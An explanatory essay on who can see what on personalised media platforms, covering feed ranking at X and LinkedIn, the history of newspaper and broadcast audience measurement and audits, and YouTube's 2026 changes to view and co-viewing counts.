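# Who sees what, and why, on personalised media platforms: the information gap between platforms, users, producers and regulators

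## The parties, the feed and what each side can see

A personalised media platform is an online service that chooses a separate selection of posts, videos, songs or news for each person who opens it. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn work this way. The software that selects and orders the items is called a recommender system, and its most familiar product is the feed, a ranked list that a person scrolls through. Two people who open the same app at the same moment usually get different lists, and neither can see the other's.

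Several parties have an interest in what those lists contain. The platform runs the recommender system and keeps its records. Users read, watch and scroll. Producers supply the content, and include anyone whose work a platform distributes, from a national broadcaster to a teenager with a phone. Regulators enforce the law, which in the European Union is chiefly the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Its strictest duties apply to "very large platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The public also has an interest, including people who never open the app, and journalists and academics investigate on the public's behalf.

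Only platforms hold the data needed to understand how a recommender system behaves. In *Seeing What Others Are Seeing*, a study of EU transparency law, Leerssen (2023) attributes much public anxiety to this fact, including users' suspicion that platforms secretly bury their posts and election observers' worry about political advertisements that leave no public trace.

### One feed request, step by step

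When a user opens the app, it sends a request to the platform's servers, which have a fraction of a second to answer. X is the best example because it was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in detail. X (2026) lists the stages of answering a request, in order, in the documentation for the version it rewrote in 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through the previous version, from 2025. LinkedIn's engineers describe a similar sequence for their feed.

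The system begins by gathering candidates. On X, some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from a search across the whole platform for posts that match the user's past behaviour. In the 2025 version, this produced about 1,700 posts per request. The first cut in one of LinkedIn's retrieval systems reduces billions of documents to tens of thousands by keeping only those that a member's connections wrote or interacted with (*Connected Content Retriever*, 2026). An item that misses this cut never receives a score. Its producer sees only that few people viewed it, and cannot tell whether it ranked low or was never ranked.

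Next, a model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate post. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on algorithmic filtering, uses the researcher Narayanan's description of this step, in which the system works out how similar users responded to similar posts. Neither the user nor the producer sees the predictions.

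The system then turns the predictions into a single score by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

Actions the platform wants have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B, with chances of 5%, 3% and 0.1%, scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25 and ranks first. If the platform lowers the weight of a reply to 2, A scores 0.07 and B 0.01, so A ranks first even though users' predicted behaviour hasn't changed. In X's 2025 release, all 30 weights had a default of zero because X sets the real values elsewhere, so outsiders could read the formula but couldn't tell which behaviour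 it rewarded.

Before scoring posts, X drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts with authors or words the user has muted. After scoring, it removes posts it classes as spam or violent. Other rules adjust the score. With the default settings of the 2025 code, a reply by someone the user does not follow kept 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. Platforms can also use such rules to demote an item, which means lowering its visibility without removing it. Users know the rules they set themselves, such as a muted word, but cannot directly see the rest.

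Finally, the system sorts the remaining posts, keeps the top of the list and mixes in advertisements and other modules, such as suggested accounts to follow. The user sees only the finished page.

After showing a feed, a platform keeps a log whose basic unit is the impression, one showing of one item to one user. Platforms keep these records for their own purposes, chiefly to train the next model. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses up to 1,000 recent impressions per member, each paired with what the member did in response. A log can also hold inferences, such as the political leaning of posts. X's 2025 code includes a function, off by default, that records how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received.

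Even so, the platform's own records are incomplete. LinkedIn's training data include only about one in ten of the impressions that drew no click. That works for training a model, but it would mislead anyone who treated the data as a full record of what members saw. Records of items that were considered but never shown are even less complete. At the Chinese shopping app Taobao, the ranking model scores hundreds of candidates per request, and *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) calls it infeasible to keep every one that users never saw. Taobao's engineers keep the 200 highest-scoring per session.

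Platforms can also lose the reasons for their past choices. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily, so running today's model on last month's request may give a different result. A platform that wants to explain a choice later has to save the explanation when it makes the choice. *PILOT* (2025), a research tool that lets people write rules for their own feeds, stores a trace for each of up to 2,000 candidate posts, including hidden ones. This shows that saving explanations is possible, though on a small scale and with explicit rules, which are far easier to record than the workings of a learned model.

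### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party to a market knows things that matter to the others and that they cannot easily learn. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded the economics prize to George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz for their work on the subject, gave everyday examples: borrowers know more than lenders about whether they will repay, and managers know more than shareholders about a firm's profits. On personalised feeds, a person could in principle learn what others see by asking a thousand strangers to hand over their phones, but this would take a lot of effort.

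*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two forms of the problem between an agent, who acts, and a principal, whose welfare depends on the action. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent did. A patient, for example, cannot check whether the physician was as diligent as possible. With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal does not, so the principal may see exactly what the agent did and still be unable to judge whether it was the right thing to do.

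This division can be adapted to platforms. Who was shown what is a hidden fact that a copy of the log would reveal. The hidden conduct is why the platform chose to show it, which the log may not explain. Arrow explains that the principal cannot work out the agent's action from the result alone, because other causes also affect the result. In a feed, those causes include the user's past clicks, the behaviour of similar users and what producers posted that hour.

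In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from public pages, which meant less news. The company said the change would be good for people's well-being. Leerssen points to other possible motives. Pages that lost free distribution might buy advertising to replace it, and less news might quieten the controversy over disinformation. A complete record of impressions from before and after the change would show how much less news users saw, and which users were affected, but not which motive mattered most.

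Mittelstadt (2016), in *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems*, notes that the internal rules of a learned model are not designed for people to understand, so the reasons for a particular result may be inaccessible to everyone, including the platform. The question of why a user sees a post therefore covers both what the company wanted, which its staff can state, and why the model scored one post higher than another, which they perhaps cannot. Leerssen, following the media scholars Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann, similarly concedes that platforms do not fully understand their own services, but adds that they have the data that could be used to study them.

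### The claim that nobody can see the whole

The best-known account of what this does to a society is *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, by Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) at the University of Amsterdam. They start from two features of personalised services. Each person's experience is unique, and differs from other people's by an unknown amount. It is also private, since people mostly use these services alone. They call the result an "experience cocoon", whose contents others do not know and cannot compare with their own.

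Bodo and colleagues describe two losses. Individuals lose a guide to what other people are seeing. The evening television news, the newspaper's front page, the campaign poster and the shop window informed people about the world and also about what their neighbours had probably seen. Society loses the ability to combine people's experiences, and so to notice that something is going wrong and change course. The researchers call this an unprecedented level of information asymmetry. Producers also know very little about who receives their work, and the few who do have some information have no incentive to share it.

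The argument relies on a contrast with traditional media. On the supply side, they write, information about products, owners, staff, circulation, advertisers and likely income was more or less public or cheap to produce. On the demand side, research firms and statistical offices regularly measured what people read and watched. They say only that the old markets "seem to have been" very transparent by comparison, and the claim still needs testing. A circulation figure gives the number of copies but doesn't show which articles people read. Mittelstadt adds that editors can normally explain why they ran a story, but that doesn't mean they publish the explanation. Newspapers and broadcasters may have been open about only some things.

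Bodo and colleagues compared platforms with banks, which are also opaque by nature but face disclosure duties, stress tests and independent audits. They expected personalised media to go without such tools for the foreseeable future, but the DSA followed five years later. It obliges very large platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create, and it lets vetted researchers, whom a regulator has approved for a stated project, apply for non-public data. The 2017 article also raises in passing the possibility that the cocoons are unknowable, but they are not strictly so, since where a log exists, the obstacle is access to it.

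Access matters more on personalised platforms than it did with print. A newspaper's front page is the same for all its readers, so anyone with a copy can see what every reader was shown. If 1,000 users of a platform each receive 200 items, there are 200,000 impressions in total. Those impressions could come from the same 200 items shown to everyone, from 200,000 different items with no overlap between users, or from anything in between. Publishing the total therefore doesn't reveal how much users' feeds overlap. Working that out requires knowing which user received which item.

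The record of items the system considered but did not show is even larger. If each request returns 20 items, those 1,000 users make 10,000 requests. At X's 1,700 candidates per request, the system considers 17 million candidates, or 85 for every item shown. If each of LinkedIn's 1.2 billion members also received 200 items, that would make 240 billion impressions.

### Four questions to ask of any feed

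A disclosure can be truthful and still answer a different question from the one somebody asked. It helps to keep four of them apart:

1. What was available?
2. To whom did the platform show it?
3. Why did the platform choose it?
4. Who paid or profited?

The first question concerns the stock of items and the candidates for a particular request. The second concerns exposure, meaning what appeared in front of a person or group, not what they could have found or what they clicked. Exposure includes reach, the number of different people who received an item at least once. The third question covers weights, rules and motives. The fourth covers money, which can also be part of the answer to the third.

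The table gives each party's usual position. Its entries on EU law follow the accounts of the DSA in Leerssen and in Bekavac and Mayer.

| Party | What was available? | To whom did the platform show it? | Why did the platform choose it? | Who paid or profited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The full stock; for past requests, often only some of the losing candidates | Every impression it has kept | Its own goals, weights and rules, but not always the model's reasons | Its own sales of advertising and subscriptions |
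| User | Whatever search and account pages turn up | Their own feed only | In the EU, a plain-language list of the main ranking factors | Labels on advertisements |
| Producer | Their own items | Limited audience figures | In the EU, a notice when the platform restricts an item under its rules | Their own spending and income |
| Regulator | Data on request, from very large platforms in the EU | Data on request, from the same platforms | An explanation of the system's design and logic, on demand | Public advertising archives, and data on request |
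| Public and researchers | Public posts | Samples from volunteers or test accounts; platform data for vetted researchers | Published code, where it exists, and the same list that users get | Public advertising archives |

Several of these cells, the regulator's above all, describe a right to ask. What a regulator learns by asking is another matter.

The last column is less simple than it looks, because payment can affect a feed in more than one way. The obvious way is advertising, which in Leerssen's account amounts to paid priority within the recommender system. The effect of subscriptions is harder to trace. On X a user can buy the blue checkmark that once marked accounts whose identity the company had verified. Bekavac and Mayer found that, by default, X's published 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with the checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone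 else. In the 2025 version those multipliers no longer ran, and the checkmark was instead an input to the ranking model. It might raise or lower a post's score, but the published code does not contain the amount, so only someone with access to the model could work it out.

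## How newspaper and broadcast audiences were measured and published

Bodo and colleagues contrast platforms with traditional media, and the strength of that contrast depends on how open traditional media were. In the United States, little of that openness began voluntarily. Publishers named their owners because Congress made it a condition of cheap postage, and they let auditors check their circulation because advertisers did not trust their figures. Ratings companies accepted audits after a congressional committee publicly questioned their methods.

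### Owners, circulation and paid articles

In the early twentieth century, publishers of US periodicals had to answer questions under oath to get the low second-class postage rate. The postmaster asked who the proprietors were, whether they had a financial interest in any business the publication covered, and whether competing firms could advertise in it at the usual rates. The answers went to the Post Office, and readers saw only a printed line confirming the paper's second-class status.

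In 1912 a Senate committee reported a common belief that many periodicals had secret owners, and that readers were misled because they did not know whose interests a paper represented. Congress responded with the Newspaper Publicity Act, a section of that year's Post Office Appropriation Act. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913) reproduces its text. Every April and October, newspapers and magazines had to file a sworn statement naming their editors, publisher, business managers and owners. A corporation also had to name its stockholders and known creditors, except those holding less than 1%. Daily newspapers had to add their average paid circulation for the previous six months. The publisher had to print the statement in the publication. The act exempted religious, fraternal, temperance and scientific publications. A separate clause required publishers to label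 any article that someone had paid to place as an "advertisement", and set a fine of $50 to $500 for failing to do so.

Two New York newspaper publishers sued, arguing that the law regulated journalism rather than the mail, and that it forced them to reveal intimate details of their business and give up valuable space to print them. The court upheld the law because it attached conditions to a subsidy. According to the government's brief, the Post Office made about $70 million a year on letters and lost the same amount on newspapers and magazines. Since the public was paying to distribute these papers, Congress could insist that the public know who controlled them. The judges thought it reasonable to include creditors, because a large debt can give a lender as much control as an owner has. They declined to endorse any wider power over the press, so the case does not settle whether Congress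 could demand the same from a publisher that took no subsidy.

The circulation figure was given under oath, but the act provided for no independent check. Publishers had a reason to exaggerate because advertisers paid according to circulation. In 1914 advertisers, agencies and publishers set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations, whose auditors compared publishers' claims with their business records. An article in Advertising & Selling (1920), a trade magazine, credited advertising agencies with creating the bureau.

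### Broadcasts that anyone could record

US broadcasters had to disclose more than newspapers because they needed a licence. Since 1965 the Federal Communications Commission has required stations to keep a file that anyone may inspect. The files, which are now online, include ownership reports, lists of programmes about local issues, and records of who bought political advertising and at what price.

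Broadcasts were also easy to check, since one recording, like one copy of a front page, shows what the whole audience could see. In the UK, the regulator Ofcom requires television channels to keep recordings of their output for 60 days and radio stations for 42 days. When someone complains about a programme, Ofcom's staff can ask for the recording and watch what the complainant watched. Outsiders can also record broadcasts without any data from the networks, as Vanderbilt University in Tennessee has done with the US networks' evening news since 1968. Local stations add their own news and advertisements, so a complete national archive would need a recorder for each station, though not for each viewer.

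### From copies to people

*Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988) explains that radio audiences were harder to measure than print audiences because listening was free, so there were no newsstand sales, subscriptions or ticket receipts to audit. In the late 1920s advertisers were paying for whole programmes without knowing who heard them. In 1929 the researcher Archibald Crossley persuaded them to sponsor a continuous telephone survey that asked people what they had listened to. The survey was fairly easy to run because a programme's whole audience listened at the same time.

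Ratings companies have reported the same two numbers, the rating and the share, ever since. The rating is the percentage of all homes, or all people in some group, that tune to a programme. The share is the percentage of those using a radio or television at the time that tune to it. If 400 homes out of 1,000 have the television on and 100 of them are watching the news, the news has a rating of 10% and a share of 25%.

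Broadcast audiences have been measured with diaries, set meters and people meters. In a diary survey, people write down what they watch or hear, so accuracy depends on their memory and effort. Diaries are still used for US radio, although MediaPost's *Nielsen Audio Updating Methods, Puts Diary Accreditation On Hiatus* (2026) reports that Nielsen, the main US ratings company, paused their accreditation for six months in July 2026 to revise its methods. A set meter records the channel automatically, but Arbitron warned in a New York ratings report (1963) that such a meter could not detect whether anyone was watching. The people meter addressed this with a button that each member of the household was asked to press when they started and stopped watching. Nielsen had a monopoly on US network television ratings until 1983, when the British company AGB announced a people-meter service with a larger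 sample at a lower price. By September 1987, both companies were running people-meter services.

Portable meters detect the sound of a broadcast, so they can register viewing in a bar or a friend's house. In August 2026 Nielsen announced fuller use of a version that resembles a smart watch and needs no login. Even this version measures only whether the wearer is within earshot of the programme, not whether they are paying attention to it.

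### How a panel works, and who pays

Most of these instruments depend on a panel, a sample of people or households whose media use is taken to represent that of a population. The company randomly selects homes from a list that covers the country as fully as possible and tries to persuade them to take part. Many refuse, and technicians install meters in the homes that agree. Each day the company discards unusable data, such as data from faulty meters or from people who have stopped pressing their buttons, and may fill some gaps with estimates. AAPOR's *Using Designed Data to Correct for Errors in Big Data* (2023) puts Nielsen's national panel at about 45,000 households.

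The company then weights the results, because some kinds of household are harder to recruit. Suppose Spanish-speaking homes are 20% of a country but only 10% of the panel. If 30% of Spanish-speaking homes and 5% of other homes watch a programme, its true rating is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10%. The unweighted panel gives 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5%, which understates the audience by a quarter. Weighting corrects this by counting each Spanish-speaking home as two homes and each other home as 0.89.

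Weighting only works if the homes in the panel watch the same things as the homes that are missing. If recruiters have mostly signed up bilingual families, counting them twice will still understate the audience for Spanish-language programmes. Weighting also adds no information about the group. In a panel of 5,000, the estimate for Spanish-speaking homes still comes from 500 homes instead of the 1,000 that a proportionate panel would include.

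Finally, the company multiplies the rating by a universe estimate, its figure for the number of homes or people in the whole group. Rijo (2026) points out in *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency* that revising a universe estimate changes reported audiences even if nobody has changed what they watch. If 4% of homes in a group watch a programme, the reported audience is 800,000 homes when the company estimates the group at 20 million homes, but 1 million if it raises that estimate to 25 million.

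Ratings were not public, and they were expensive to produce, contrary to what Bodo and colleagues suggest. Beville put the cost of US broadcast ratings in the late 1980s at more than $160 million a year. Each company could afford them because many subscribers shared the cost, and anyone could subscribe at a published price. Advertisers and their agencies paid only about 15%. Broadcasters and other media companies paid most of the rest, although ratings determined what they could charge for advertising and often whether their executives kept their jobs.

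### The limits of a sample

Even a perfectly random panel in which nobody refuses to take part will differ from the population by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the rating as a fraction and n is the number of homes. For a 10% rating in a panel of 5,000 homes, this gives 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 5,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. The true rating is probably between 9.2% and 10.8%, which is accurate enough to sell advertising. The estimate gets much worse for small audiences. The table compares a panel of 5,000, roughly the size of the UK's television panel for many years, with one of 42,000, the size that PPC Land gives for Nielsen's in 2026.

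| True audience | Expected homes, panel of 5,000 | Margin (points) | Expected homes, panel of 42,000 | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | ±0.83 | 4,200 | ±0.29 |
| 1% | 50 | ±0.28 | 420 | ±0.10 |
| 0.1% | 5 | ±0.09 | 42 | ±0.03 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | Larger than the estimate | 4 | ±0.01 |

In the smaller panel, an audience of 0.1% is about five homes, and the margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate. The formula is only approximate for so few homes. A more exact calculation gives a range of about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the largest plausible audience is about seven times the smallest.

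This did not matter much when a few channels shared most of the viewing. But suppose viewers are spread evenly over 1,000 programmes, each watched in 0.1% of homes. By chance alone, about one programme in eight would be watched in two panel homes or fewer, which would make its audience look less than half its real size. About seven programmes would not be watched in any panel home. The panel would need about 555,000 homes to measure each of these programmes with the same relative error as the one with a 10% rating.

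Companies can average several weeks of data, as Arbitron did in 1963 with its four-week ratings. This helps less than adding new homes, because the panel consists largely of the same households every week. Companies can also add data from set-top boxes and smart televisions, which cover far more homes. Nielsen has replaced its panel-only ratings with ratings that combine panel and device data. The devices do not record who is in the room, so Nielsen uses a machine-learning model to estimate who lives in each home.

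### The 1963 hearings and the audits that followed

In the early 1960s the industry treated ratings as facts, but few outsiders knew how companies produced them. Oren Harris, an Arkansas congressman, opened an investigation in 1960 and held public hearings in 1963 and 1964. One ratings company, Conlan, could not show that it had done its fieldwork, according to Television Digest (1963). Harris said that "chains of gold" tied broadcasters to ratings, and Buzzard (1990) used the phrase as the title of a history of the business, *Chains of Gold*.

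Harris's staff proposed that companies publish each rating as a range. A 10% rating would have appeared as 9.2% to 10.8%, showing buyers that many programmes had no clear lead over those ranked below them. The broadcasters' Rating Council largely opposed this. The industry kept single figures, but its new minimum standards, in force from March 1964, required companies to supply a table of sampling errors with them. Companies also had to disclose how and why they had weighted their data, according to the trade magazine Sponsor (1964).

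Harris's committee decided against government regulation. It concluded in its January 1966 report that a law would burden the government and would probably achieve no more than effective self-regulation. By then the industry had created the Broadcast Rating Council, now the Media Rating Council (MRC), which sets standards for ratings services and accredits those that pass an annual audit. The council's chief executive described the process to Congress in *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (Ivie, 2009). An accounting firm examines how the service chooses its sample, tests its meters and calculates its ratings. A committee of MRC members reviews the draft report, and the board votes on accreditation. The members are broadcasters, publishers, advertisers and agencies; ratings companies cannot join.

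The ratings company pays for its own audit, which looks like a conflict of interest. Under the Media Rating Council's *MRC Board Position*, the council chooses the auditor, which reduces the problem. The council's members have their own interests because they buy and sell advertising based on these ratings, but buyers and sellers usually want errors in opposite directions.

The audit reports run to as many as 400 pages, and members must sign a confidentiality agreement to read them. Without the consent of both the ratings company and the auditor, the council can publicly announce only whether it has granted, denied, suspended or withdrawn accreditation. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that are accredited must disclose their response rates, sampling methods and adjustments, but only to their customers. People who traded on ratings could therefore learn much more about the ratings'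 quality than the public could.

### Joint industry committees

Much of Europe instead used joint industry committees, in which broadcasters, advertisers and agencies decide together what to measure, hire a research company to measure it and agree to use the results. This gives them one audience currency, a set of figures that buyers and sellers of advertising both accept as the basis for trade. In the UK, the BBC and its commercial rivals relied on separate audience figures, which often disagreed. In 1981 they replaced these with figures from a shared body, the Broadcasters' Audience Research Board, now called Barb. It publishes figures for the most popular programmes for free and sells the detailed data to subscribers.

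Such a committee controls the survey's design from the start, whereas the MRC audits a product that a private company has already built. A single currency also avoids arguments about whose number to use, but if the committee's method misses a kind of viewing, there may be no rival figure that would help anyone notice.

The United States now also has a joint industry committee, but it certifies competing services instead of commissioning one. MediaPost's *U.S. JIC Recertifies Comscore, iSpot, VideoAmp For 'Transactability'* (2026) reports that the committee has approved three of Nielsen's rivals as national currencies for 2026 to 2028. A MediaPost commentary, *The MRC Vs. The JIC*, asked whether the committee was a way to bypass the MRC and the arrangement the industry had reached with Congress in the 1960s.

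### When the ratings were wrong

Measurement companies are most likely to undercount the people they find hardest to recruit. When Arbitron introduced portable meters for radio in the late 2000s, stations with Black and Hispanic audiences complained that its panels contained too few of their listeners. A House committee held a hearing on this in December 2009, and Ivie gave it charts showing how many panel members aged 18 to 34 supplied usable data each day.

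Nielsen's television panel deteriorated during the Covid-19 pandemic. It had also excluded homes that watched television only over the internet, and Nielsen acknowledged that this biased its results, according to S&P Global (2021). A separate error undercounted people watching in places such as bars and restaurants. The Video Advertising Bureau, which represents sellers of television advertising, estimated that this error alone had cost them $700 million in revenue. Fortune (2022) reported that Nielsen neither confirmed nor disputed the figure.

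The Media Rating Council (MRC) suspended accreditation of Nielsen's national television service in September 2021 and restored it in April 2023. In the council's *MRC Reinstates Accreditation of Nielsen National Television Service* (2023), Ivie said two commitments from Nielsen had been especially important: to improve its estimates of internet-only homes, and to tell users more about the variability of its figures, a subject the 1964 standards had already covered.

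The larger datasets brought different errors. Nielsen's combined service won accreditation in January 2025. In the first half of that year, its figures for viewers aged 25 to 54 were on average more than 10% lower than a year earlier, according to TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service*. The MRC said the changes seemed unusual, and also found too few Hispanic and Spanish-dominant homes in the panel. In September 2025 it told Nielsen to fix its population estimates, modelling, weighting and panel or lose accreditation. Nielsen's changes have included a new method for estimating Spanish-speaking households and a correction to stop its model from skewing towards older residents, and the service has kept its accreditation.

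Radio measurement fared worse. In October 2026 the MRC withdrew accreditation from Nielsen's portable meters in Baltimore, Jacksonville, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and denied it in 18 other markets (Jacobson, 2026, *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets*).

These cases support the claim that traditional media were more transparent, though they do not show that the numbers were reliable. Nielsen's errors lasted for months or years, and its clients could not correct them themselves. But auditors had access to the raw data, competitors and trade bodies could compare the ratings with other evidence, and the council could threaten a commercially significant penalty.

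### An audience made for advertisers

Some scholars object to ratings on grounds that better sampling would not answer. Buzzard describes broadcasting as a business that sells audiences to advertisers. On this view, the audience is a product, and the buyers' needs determine what a rating describes. Ien Ang argued in *Desperately Seeking the Audience* (1991) that "the television audience" was a category the industry had constructed for its own purposes. People watch while cooking, arguing or falling asleep, but a rating counts them all as identical viewers. Eileen Meehan argued in 1990 that ratings companies measured the consumers advertisers wanted to reach rather than the viewing public.

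The emphasis on viewers aged 25 to 54 fits this argument, since a large share of US national advertising money depends on guarantees about younger audiences. A fall in viewing among 80-year-olds would have worried Nielsen's clients less. Ratings still describe real audiences, though, and they can be wrong. Conlan's missing fieldwork was a failure by any standard, and a panel that leaves out Spanish-speaking homes measures the audience incorrectly. The critics argue that the industry chose what to measure. It had little commercial reason to find out whether viewers understood or trusted the news.

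### Why the editor chose the story

None of these systems covered editorial decisions. The 1912 act made public who owned a newspaper and which articles were paid for, but an owner could still have the editor drop a story without outsiders knowing. Recordings of broadcasts do not include the material a station rejected.

Researchers who wanted to know how editors chose stories needed an editor's cooperation. David Manning White's *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950) studied one wire editor at a small American newspaper, whom White called Mr Gates. For a week Mr Gates, who used about a tenth of the agency copy he received, kept the rest and wrote down after each shift why he had rejected it. Some of his reasons were practical, such as a lack of space, while others were plainly personal, including a dislike of suicide stories and a suspicion that an item was propaganda. White relied on Mr Gates's own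 account of his motives.

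## Counting an audience on a platform

A platform does not need a panel to count its audience, because its servers record every play. This removes the sampling error that makes small television audiences hard to measure. But the platform decides what to count, does the counting and chooses what to publish, and it often benefits from a larger number. Anyone relying on such a figure needs to know what counts as a view, whether it counts devices or people, who produced and audited it, who may see it, and whether it measures the same thing as figures for other media.

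### What counts as a view

Since 24 August 2026 YouTube has counted a view from the first frame of a video, according to its blog (YouTube, 2026). A video that starts playing by itself while someone scrolls past counts as a view, but seeing only the thumbnail, the still picture that advertises the video, does not. A view is now closer to an impression than to a decision to watch. YouTube has kept its older, stricter count under the name "engaged view", which requires a click or a play that lasts beyond the opening seconds. YouTube doesn't say how many seconds.

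YouTube's new rule for counting views matches those of TikTok and Instagram and replaces its separate rules for different formats, according to Daily Research News' *YouTube Measurement Change* (2026). Platforms have often counted views differently. An older comparison by Digiday shows that Snapchat counted a view as soon as a video started, while Twitter counted one only after the video had played for two seconds with at least half the picture on screen. The same viewing behaviour could therefore produce very different totals on the two services.

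A change of definition also makes it harder to compare a video's views over time. YouTube did not recalculate old totals, and PPC Land's *Explaining YouTube views* points out that nothing in the data marks where the new rule begins. A channel's views may jump in late August 2026 even if its audience behaved exactly as it did in July.

YouTube defines a view more strictly when advertisers are paying. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, an advertisement in Shorts, its feed of short videos, adds to the public view count as soon as it starts, but becomes a billable view only if the viewer clicks or watches for at least ten seconds. YouTube also discards plays it considers illegitimate, such as the same video running in several browser tabs. Outsiders cannot check how well this filter works, because they see only the filtered total.

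### From devices to people

Even a perfect count of plays doesn't show how many people watched, because one person can watch a video five times and a family of four can watch it once on the same television. Shared viewing has become a bigger problem as more people watch YouTube on televisions, where the company says they watch more than a billion hours of it every day.

YouTube estimates the number of co-viewers, the other people watching the same set. It says it does not use cameras or microphones. *YouTube estimates three TV viewers where analytics counted one device* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September the company named demographic patterns, video genre and viewing times as inputs. YouTube published neither the model nor a margin of error. When Tubefilter (2026) asked how YouTube decided that several people were watching, a spokesperson referred the site to a video that did not answer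 the question. In November YouTube added that it calibrates the model against other sources, including industry panels.

*CTV Co-viewing Rate Estimation Using Online Surveys*, by the Google researchers Fan, Liu and Vaver, describes a model with the same kinds of input. "CTV" stands for connected television, a set that can play video from the internet. The paper shows how this kind of estimate works, but its surveys date from 2020 and 2021, so the current model may differ.

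Google showed some viewers a question in place of an advertisement: "Including yourself, how many people are watching this TV right now?" They could answer one, two, three, or four or more, decline to answer, or skip the survey. The question disappeared after 30 seconds, and no user received it more than once in 35 days. The researchers collected over a million responses worldwide and discarded suspiciously fast ones. They then weighted the rest to match the mix of viewers, times and genres in YouTube's logs, much as a ratings company weights its panel.

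A million responses were still too few to estimate every case directly, since 13 demographic groups, 48 time slots and hundreds of genres make tens of thousands of combinations. The researchers instead measured the effect of each factor separately and multiplied the effects together:

people per play = 1 + (overall average − 1) × viewer factor × time factor × genre factor

The 1 in the formula is the person who answered the survey, and the rest estimates how many companions that person has. For women aged 25 to 34, the viewer factor was about 1.2, meaning 20% more companions than average. Suppose the overall average is 1.5 people per play, and the factors for evenings and films are 1.3 and 1.4. A film that a 30-year-old woman plays in the evening then counts as 1 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.4, or about 2.1 people. A fitness video that a young man plays in the morning, with factors of 0.8, 0.7 and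 0.6, counts as about 1.2 people. A final adjustment keeps the average across all plays equal to the survey's.

The estimates were fairly accurate for groups of plays. Fan and colleagues compared predictions with survey answers for about 1,400 combinations of viewer, time and genre, and found a correlation of 0.82. The model overestimated the number of people watching in groups where viewers mostly watched alone, and underestimated it where they mostly watched together. For individual plays, it was hardly better than a model that gave every play the same average. Its typical error was 0.92 people, compared with 0.94 for the simpler model.

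This kind of estimate therefore suits an advertiser whose campaign covers millions of varied plays. It is less reliable for a single channel, because genre is the only information about the video that the formula uses. It would count as many extra viewers for a cookery channel for people who live alone as for a family cookery channel whose viewers were the same ages and watched at the same times. The survey also could not detect a television playing to an empty room, so the formula counts at least one person for every play.

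Other companies measure co-viewing differently. Nielsen uses its wearable meters, while the measurement company TVision uses sensors to detect whether people are present and looking at the screen. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube counts co-viewers in a metric only creators can see*, writes that the two companies' results differ from Google's and from each other.

### What changed in November

When YouTube introduced the estimate on 5 September 2026, it appeared only in each creator's private analytics. Companies that bought advertisements through Google already had co-viewing figures for those advertisements. But Rijo notes that a brand that paid a creator directly to promote a product could only ask the creator for a screenshot. The estimate also took up to 48 hours to process, so any report that ran up to the present day showed too low a figure.

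On 16 November YouTube began adding estimated co-viewers to the public view count. The change applies to new viewing of both old and new videos, but not to past views. Mehta (2026), in *YouTube’s new ‘co-view’ count for TV estimates the number of people watching*, reports that YouTube will retire the private metric by May 2027 and give creators a "co-view rate" instead:

co-view rate = total views including co-views ÷ views without co-views

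Suppose a video has a million plays, 400,000 of them on televisions, and the model estimates that an average of 1.5 people watch each television play. This adds 200,000 co-views, so the public sees 1.2 million views. The creator also sees a co-view rate of 1.2. Without that rate, an outsider can't tell whether the total is 1.2 million plays on phones or fewer plays plus an estimate. The November change gave sponsors access to the larger number but made it harder for everyone else to work out the number of plays.

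A small example shows the combined effect of the year's two changes. A family of three watches a video twice on television, and a stranger scrolls past it on a phone, where it plays for one second. The table covers the case where YouTube correctly estimates the family's size.

| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Public views under the rules before 24 August 2026 | 2 |
| Public views from 24 August | 3 |
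| Public views from 16 November | 7 |
| Engaged views | 2 |

YouTube also gives creators a unique reach figure, which counts each person once no matter how often they watch. The family would add three to that figure but six to the public view count.

Neither change affects what creators earn, which still depends on engaged views and on "qualified" views, the ones that count towards YouTube's payment programme. The most likely reason is that an estimated extra viewer brings in no extra money. For longer videos, YouTube pays creators a share of advertising revenue, which stays the same whether the model estimates one viewer or two. For Shorts, it divides a pool of money according to views, so including estimated co-views would move money from creators with phone audiences to those with television audiences.

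The estimate can still affect income indirectly. YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, recommended the new count for "brand pitches", according to *YouTube Changed What Counts as Views (Again)* (Press Publish, 2026). Some creators were unimpressed, and *YouTube Now Guesses How Many People Are Watching Your TV* (Stinson, 2026) quotes one who thought the purpose was to inflate viewing figures for shareholders.

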